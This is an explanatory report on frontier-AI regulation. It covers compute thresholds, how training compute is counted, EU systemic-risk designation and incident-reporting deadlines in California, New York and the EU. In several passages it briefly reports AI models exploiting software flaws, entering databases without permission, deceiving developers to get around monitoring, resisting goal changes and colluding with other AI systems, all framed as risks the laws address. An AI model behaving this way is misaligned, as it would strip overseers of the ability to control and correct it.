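# Compute thresholds, systemic-risk categories and incident-reporting deadlines in AI governance

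## What are these rules for, and how do their parts fit together?

Since 2023 several governments have written rules for the small group of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The rules in the European Union, California and New York differ in length and severity, but they have the same three parts. A compute threshold sets the amount of training computation above which the law covers a model. A list of severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, defines what the developer must look for. An incident-reporting rule specifies which incidents the developer must report to a public authority, and how quickly.

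Governments know much less about these models than the companies do. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 index of corporate transparency on which developers averaged 15% for information about how their models affect the world after release.

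*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to California's law from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some of this harm has already occurred, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. So a government has to decide whom to regulate and what to demand of them before it knows which models are dangerous.

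### The basic terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on the kind of number computers use to approximate decimals. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at about 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 used about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the two states' threshold.

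FLOP measures the total number of computing operations, though people often confuse it with a speed. A 2023 US executive order set one threshold for models at 10^26 operations and another for data-centre clusters at 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster at the second threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model that reached the first. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

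The EU regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. American laws use "foundation model" for much the same thing. "Frontier model" is more confusing because it usually means one of the most capable models of the moment, but the California and New York statutes define it as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A highly capable model trained with less computation is therefore not a frontier model under those statutes.

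Under a reporting rule, an incident is any event the law requires the developer to report. A near miss is an event that could have caused a reportable harm but did not, such as when a model breaks into a hospital's network and an engineer shuts it down before any patient is harmed. Bommasani and colleagues note that governments collect reports of near misses in other industries because they reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt.

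### From threshold to report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows how the parts connect. (Its text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025).) A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds the law's compute threshold, which makes it a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

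The statute narrowly defines the risk the company has to look for as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

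Now suppose the company loses control of the model, the model disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Loss of control that causes a death is a "critical safety incident". The company must notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

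A second company has a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The same thing happens and a patient dies, but SB 53 does not require this company to report anything. Under the statute, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving its smaller models, but that encouragement does not extend to a company with no frontier model. Other laws may apply to the hospital or to the break-in.

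"Catastrophic risk" covers only harm involving a frontier model, and the definition of "critical safety incident" depends on both "catastrophic risk" and "frontier model". The 10^26 compute threshold therefore limits the scope of risk assessments and incident reports as well as the list of covered models.

An incident involving a model over the threshold does not always have to be reported either. If the first company's model gets into the hospital and does no harm, this is usually not a critical safety incident, because most events on the list require an injury or harm from a catastrophe that has happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

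### Why the law needs a measurable line

The California Report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024 and Bommasani and other academics published in June 2025, gives the fullest official account of why a legislature would accept a device as crude as a threshold. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Such rules are common. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping requirements.

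A legal threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on risk that mostly varies continuously. A developer's duties change completely at 10^26 operations, though nobody believes that a model becomes dangerous between 0.99 and 1.01 × 10^26. Legislatures also cannot directly measure a model's capacity to do harm, which is what they care about, so they use a proxy that they hope correlates with it. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidate proxies into four groups.

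| What the line measures | Example for AI | Example from another field | When a developer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplaces with ten or fewer staff keep fewer injury records | Before training |
| The cost of building the model | Training compute | US air-pollution permits at 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model's properties | Score on tests of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
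| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Their default advice is to choose the measure that fits the law's purpose. For a law about dangerous capabilities, that suggests using test results. The US federal government took this approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which bases coverage on a model's cyber capabilities in classified tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But developers' participation in that scheme is voluntary, and a binding law has practical problems that a voluntary scheme can avoid.

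Timing is the most serious problem with using a model's capabilities to decide which rules apply. A duty to handle training data in a certain way is useless if the developer learns only after release that the duty applied. Belfield makes the same argument about security, since capabilities often become apparent only once the model exists, and by then someone could have stolen it. By contrast, a company already has an estimate of the compute when it budgets for a training run.

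Compute is also easier to agree on, because there are fairly authoritative methods for counting it, while experts still dispute which capability tests to trust. Outsiders can in principle check the count, but only if they can monitor the machines. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that ran into this problem.

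Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use it alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They are even more skeptical of generic measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models and a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 does use a revenue test, but in addition to the compute threshold, to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties.

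The California Report is less settled on incidents. It argues for reporting largely because a reporting system can reveal harms that no regulator thought to list. Yet it recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, since broad criteria in other fields have left regulators with too many trivial reports. Both points are reasonable, but they conflict, because a narrow list keeps the volume of reports manageable but is likely to miss the unfamiliar events that the system is meant to find. The report partly addresses this by recommending that developers be required to report and that users be able to report voluntarily.

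### From executive order to enforceable law

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower figure was an early acknowledgement that a smaller, specialised model might be dangerous too. The order's reporting provisions had a threshold and a set of named risks, but no deadline for reporting incidents. President Trump revoked the order in January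 2025.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. Regulators can also designate models on other grounds, including capability tests and number of users.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which was much tougher than the state's current law. It would have covered models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, although the California Report describes this as a cost threshold. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Annual outside audits would have started in 2026.

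SB 1047 also defined an incident more broadly. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any event that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or a cyberattack, in one of several ways. These included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. The event didn't have to hurt anyone, so the harmless hospital break-in could well have counted.

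Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same 10^26 threshold. The objection still applied, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. But the new law placed a lighter burden on companies above the threshold. It dropped the shutdown and audit requirements and consisted mostly of duties to publish and report, which made a poor proxy easier to defend.

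Because the compute threshold may become outdated, SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are roughly the California Report's criteria. The department can only make recommendations, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold by regulation.

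New York followed California with the RAISE Act. Its governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute threshold and definition of a critical safety incident as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

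The EU has required providers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce this duty until a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order changes since 2 August 2026. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

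## How is a model's training compute counted?

Developers estimate training compute either from the model's design and the amount of data it was trained on, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which computation to include in the total is harder, and most of the rules are about that decision.

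### The two estimates

The first estimate uses the number of parameters (the weights) and the number of training tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a model reads:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

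Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 but is less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

"Active" parameters are the ones a model uses on a given token. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. The European Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters because it is meant for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For other designs, a developer has to use the general rule behind the formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. If the model in the example had a trillion parameters and used 200 billion on each token, putting the full trillion into the formula would give 9 × 10^25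 operations, five times the correct figure.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. One small language model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations, because its developer used 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission prefers compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

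The second estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it reaches in practice. If 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in total.

A developer using this method has to use the chips' peak speed for the number format it trained in, because many chips run faster on less precise numbers and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The Commission lets them leave the repeated calculations out of the count, but a utilisation figure taken from the chips' activity may include them.

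Developers have to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, so the Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore estimate 9 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that actually used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Developers whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking their compute in case it rises. The California and New York statutes give neither a formula nor a margin of error.

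### What goes into the total

Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on narrower data and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

California counts compute from pretraining and later training, including reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the model, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 7 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone is less than half of the state's threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it, so this is a frontier model in both California and New York.

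In the EU this model would have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold during pretraining, but later training can also take a model over it. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as work on the same model, including work done after release. A developer that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP before release and another 4 × 10^24 on an update has crossed the threshold, even if it sells the update under a new name. The Commission says in its published answers to developers' questions that it chose this broad definition because it is currently hard to define which changes are large enough to make a new model.

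The EU's total also includes computation outside training itself. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The main example is synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If the data are not publicly accessible, the developer must count the computation used to generate them, including data it discarded. For example, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten.

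Generating synthetic training data can add a lot of compute. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, since its weights aren't being adjusted. Generating a trillion tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 4 × 10^23 operations, while training the same model on the best tenth of those tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^23. A count that excluded the discarded text would omit most of the total compute.

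The Commission's annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule covers the updates to the model's weights. Its reasoning about discarded samples suggests that a model's failed attempts at a task also count. This second point is an inference, and it could determine whether a model meets the compute threshold if most of its training compute was used for reinforcement learning.

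| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
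| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Some of these exclusions are practical. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. Excluding safety tests means that extra testing cannot push a developer's model over the threshold. The exclusion of scoring models is harder to reconcile with the general rule, since a model trained on another model's scores benefits from that other model.

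This broad count applies to the 10^25 threshold. For less powerful models, including when a developer is determining whether its model is "general-purpose", the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. The threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 operations, and the model must also be able to produce language, or images or video from text.

The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has warned that the list of exclusions may change with the technology, but its later answers to developers repeat the rules on synthetic data. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the changes did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose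 models.

### When one company modifies another's model

Companies often train an existing model further for their own purposes. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes are significant, and uses compute as the indicator. The company becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

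The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. A fixed number would therefore have covered fairly small changes to large models and missed large changes to small ones.

A separate rule applies to companies that do not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took. If that model poses systemic risk, they instead use a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other general-purpose models, they use a third of 10^23 operations.

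This fallback can have the odd result that a company's legal duties depend on how open the original developer has been. Suppose the original model took 4.5 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 5 × 10^24. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 1.5 × 10^25, so the second company is well below it. But if the first developer keeps its figure secret and the second company cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24 and the same work makes the second company a provider.

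A company whose modification exceeds the compute threshold usually has to document only its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are large enough at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Some cases are unclear. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, for example, which of the two counts as having modified it may depend on who controls the weights.

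Neither New York nor California has a one-third rule. The National Law Review says New York's law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using, or intending to use, the threshold amount of compute. California defines the term in much the same way. On a plain reading, a company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to somebody else's 2 × 10^26 model is not a frontier developer, because it has not used the threshold amount itself. However, the National Law Review advises that fine-tuning and material modifications need closer assessment.

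### Distilled models

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation, so a law that relies on a compute threshold may miss a capable model.

The Commission counts the computation a teacher model uses to generate a student model's training data, unless those data are public. It does not count the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, generates 5 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, and training the student on them takes another 9 × 10^23. The student's total is 2.9 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU threshold, although the teacher's training compute was eleven times the threshold.

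A developer that buys a teacher model's outputs through another company's online service is supposed to count the operations that produced them, but it may not know how large the teacher is.

The rules are less clear for a company that distils its own model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and says it therefore reads "model" broadly. The smaller version might then count as part of the same model as its teacher, with the same duties, even though training it took little compute.

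The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate category for models made by distilling a frontier model, as Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes. This was the only provision in these laws that dealt with distillation by name. The final version published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced the article of the law containing that category. The new definition, given in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, is based on compute and does not include the distillation category. It matches California's definition, so a distilled model now has to exceed 10^26 operations in its own right to be covered.

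### Who checks the figure

Developers count their own training compute. A company that notifies the European Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it arrived at that number. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers their computational resources, and the AI Office can ask for this documentation.

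This system is weak because only developers whose own count exceeds the threshold have to notify the Commission. If a developer undercounts and arrives at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it sends no notification, and the AI Office would have to become suspicious and request the documentation to check the figure. A developer that released the model under a free and open-source licence may not have prepared that documentation, because open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from the duty to do so.

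The AI Office's power to test models would not help much here, because testing a finished model shows what it can do but not how many operations were used to train it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those are not enough.

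The National Law Review advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" recording their computing assumptions and whether New York's law applies to them, so companies there also make the first decision about whether they are covered.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's rules, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements. None had an independent technical way to verify reported compute or check whether a developer had disclosed all its training runs. The paper also assessed 20 possible hardware-based measures for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated how close each was to use.

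Cloud companies' billing records are the most readily available source. They already show which chips a customer rented and for how long, which is everything the hardware formula needs except utilisation. A regulator could use them to catch a badly wrong estimate. However, each company's records cover only its own customers, and they do not cover developers that own their data centres.

Signs such as power use and network traffic can also help distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Software that analyses such signs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari cautions that nobody has systematically tested this software against developers who disguise their work. Electricity use is easy to measure at a large site, but climate simulations also use a lot of power, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

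The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have performance counters that track operations, but these are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers these existing counters the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat. Purpose-built counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

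In the EU, whether computation counts toward a model's training compute depends partly on its purpose. The Commission includes running a model to generate training data but excludes running it to test its safety, although both involve the same sort of computation. Even with a perfect count of all computation, an inspector would need the developer's records to know what each job was for. Hardware checks could set an upper limit on a company's figure, but would not replace an audit of those records.

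### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs usually take place in huge data centres, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Newer methods let developers spread a run across many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine the results, so they exchange far less data than chips in one building would.

Splitting a training run across several sites does not change its legal compute count, because an operation counts the same wherever it is performed. A developer might split a run because no single power grid can supply enough electricity. Splitting does make it harder to catch a developer that lies about the total, since the billing records at any one site would show only a small part of the run.

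In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety research group, simulated a developer trying to avoid detection. The developer used small sites with ordinary internet connections and had a limit of two years. The hardware needed to exceed the EU threshold cost about $31 million. Exceeding California's cost $3.8 billion, because the method becomes much less efficient as the number of sites grows.

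These estimates come from a model that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and nobody has observed a secret run on this scale. The results also suggest that hiding is less attractive than those prices imply. Rahman estimated that ordinary, well-organised training could produce an equally good model with 6.4 × 10^24 operations for the hidden run at 10^25, and 2.1 × 10^25 for the one at 10^26. In both cases, the developer could have openly trained an equally good model and stayed below the threshold it was trying to evade.

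Hiding a training run makes more sense for a developer that wants a model well above the threshold, but hiding a run that large costs more. In Rahman's results, the cheapest hidden run equivalent to more than 10^25 operations of ordinary training needed about $441 million of hardware. Rahman chose these set-ups to reach a given amount of compute at the lowest cost, so a developer aiming for quality might do better. A large AI company could afford $441 million, and distributed methods are still improving.

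Rahman recommends that governments require owners to register computing clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory. Memory matters because a site with slow chips and plenty of memory can still hold a large model. Registration would work alongside chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower reports. The cluster threshold in the 2023 US executive order would not have covered the small sites in Rahman's simulation, because it was thousands of times higher than they would reach.

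## How does the EU decide that a model poses systemic risk, and what follows?

The EU presumes that a model above its 10^25 threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model classed as posing systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

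A provider is a company, based anywhere in the world, that develops a model or has one developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission considers a model placed on the market if the company offers it for download or through an online service, or uses it internally for a process that is essential to a service for other people.

### Two thresholds, a hundredfold apart

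The EU's lower figure of 10^23 operations helps a provider determine whether its model is general-purpose. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute.

| | 10^23 operations | 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| What it indicates | The model is general-purpose | The model poses systemic risk |
| Where it comes from | The Commission's non-binding guidelines | Article 51 of the AI Act |
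| Can a model above it fall outside the category? | Yes, if it lacks significant generality | Yes, if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments |
| Can a model below it fall inside? | Yes, if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks | Yes, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | All of these, plus notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

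A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations uses fifty times the lower figure and half the higher one. Its provider has to document it and publish a summary of its training content, but doesn't have to assess systemic risks unless the model qualifies on other grounds. If the model is open-source, most of the documentation duties don't apply.

### The legal test

The compute figure is a proxy for the model's capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluators are supposed to establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The article does not name a benchmark or set a pass mark, so in practice classification depends mostly on the compute presumption.

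The legal definition of systemic risk, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues reproduce in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has three elements. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and companies that use the model. The definition has no numerical threshold comparable to California's 50 casualties or $1 billion.

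The test compares a model with the best ones available, so the same model can meet it one year and fall well short the next, but a fixed compute threshold doesn't adjust for this. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a secondary rule that does not require reopening the whole law. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review".

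### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations would have at most two weeks to notify the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks start when the model meets the test or when it becomes known that it will. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, notes that developers plan their compute in advance, so this company should notify the Commission long before the count reaches 10^25.

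The company can use the same notification to argue that its model is an exception. Article 52 lets it try to show that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, despite meeting the test. The European Commission also accepts the argument that a model over the compute threshold lacks high-impact capabilities. This argument could matter more as the most advanced models improve. For example, a model trained today with GPT-4's compute and abilities would be over the threshold, but the company could reasonably say that it was far from the most advanced.

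The company has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If the Commission disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that put off its risk assessment while waiting for an answer would have been in breach throughout. Article 52 does not set a deadline for the Commission's answer.

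Whether the provider must notify the Commission is less clear for a very efficient model, such as one that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train but performs as well as the market leaders. Article 52 requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities, and compute above 10^25 operations is only one way to establish them, so on a plain reading the provider must notify. But the Commission's published answers to providers mention notification only for models that meet the compute threshold, and describe designation by the Commission as the way to deal with risky models below it. A provider that followed those answers would probably not notify the Commission, which would then have to find the model itself.

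### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It can also designate a model if it discovers that the provider failed to give a required notification. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* notes that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release.

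Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must take into account. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the list starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If no good figure for compute is available, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training instead. It must also consider the model's reach, including how many people use it.

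For AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, the most important criterion may be what the model can do. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. A fairly small model that could run a long cyberattack without help would be a natural candidate, even though its size and training compute would not attract attention. The Commission can also update these criteria by delegated act.

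A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 sets out no equivalent procedure for a model that qualified because of its compute and later fell behind its competitors.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026 there was no confirmed official list, and the Commission's guidance pages for providers did not name any designated model, so it is unknown whether the Commission has formally designated one. A model above the threshold of 10^25 operations falls under the rules without any designation. The rules may therefore cover some models even if the Commission has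 designated none, and unofficial lists of models that probably exceed the threshold don't show whether it has designated any.

### The four duties

Article 55 places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk, on top of the duties for all general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

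The Act imposes these duties without specifying which protocols to use, how much risk is too much, or how many days count as "undue delay". The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail, including reporting deadlines.

### What signing the Code does

Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and others, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

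The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. A company does not break the law by refusing to sign it. A company that signs can still break the law, since Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

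OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories on the Commission's published list, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site Arab 48. The article does not list signatories by chapter.

A provider that has not signed the code of practice must show that it meets its duties by other adequate means, and the European Commission judges whether they are adequate. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the documents that non-signatories should submit include a report on how they intend to comply. Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and helped them catch up.

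### Which risks a provider has to consider

The safety chapter combines a broad search for risks with a short compulsory list. A signatory starts the search from five types of risk taken from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, the concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

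Many of these will not end up in a provider's assessment, because a risk also has to be systemic. The signatory considers whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. A provider could argue that discriminatory text is not a risk specific to the most advanced models, because much weaker models can write it too. Another provider might reply that discrimination becomes a different problem when a highly capable model makes decisions for thousands of businesses. In cases of doubt, under the Code, signatories should interpret the categories in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is.

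The chapter also lists many possible sources of risk for signatories to consider. Some are abilities, such as long-term planning or evading human oversight. Others are tendencies, such as resisting changes to the model's goals or colluding with other AI systems. The rest concern the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, the number of its users and how easily someone could steal it.

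Four risks skip this filter, and every signatory has to assess them for every model the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model could make an attack or accident with such materials easier or more damaging, for example by helping someone without specialist training to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model's improvement of itself or other AI systems.
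- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure, by automating the discovery of software flaws or the writing of code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, particularly over long conversations in which they do not recognise the influence.

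California's definition of catastrophic risk covers similar risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it has no equivalent to harmful manipulation. The EU entries also describe how harm might arise and set no minimum number of victims. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside these four when describing the Act's systemic risks. The Code puts fundamental rights in the broad search, so a provider has more discretion to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

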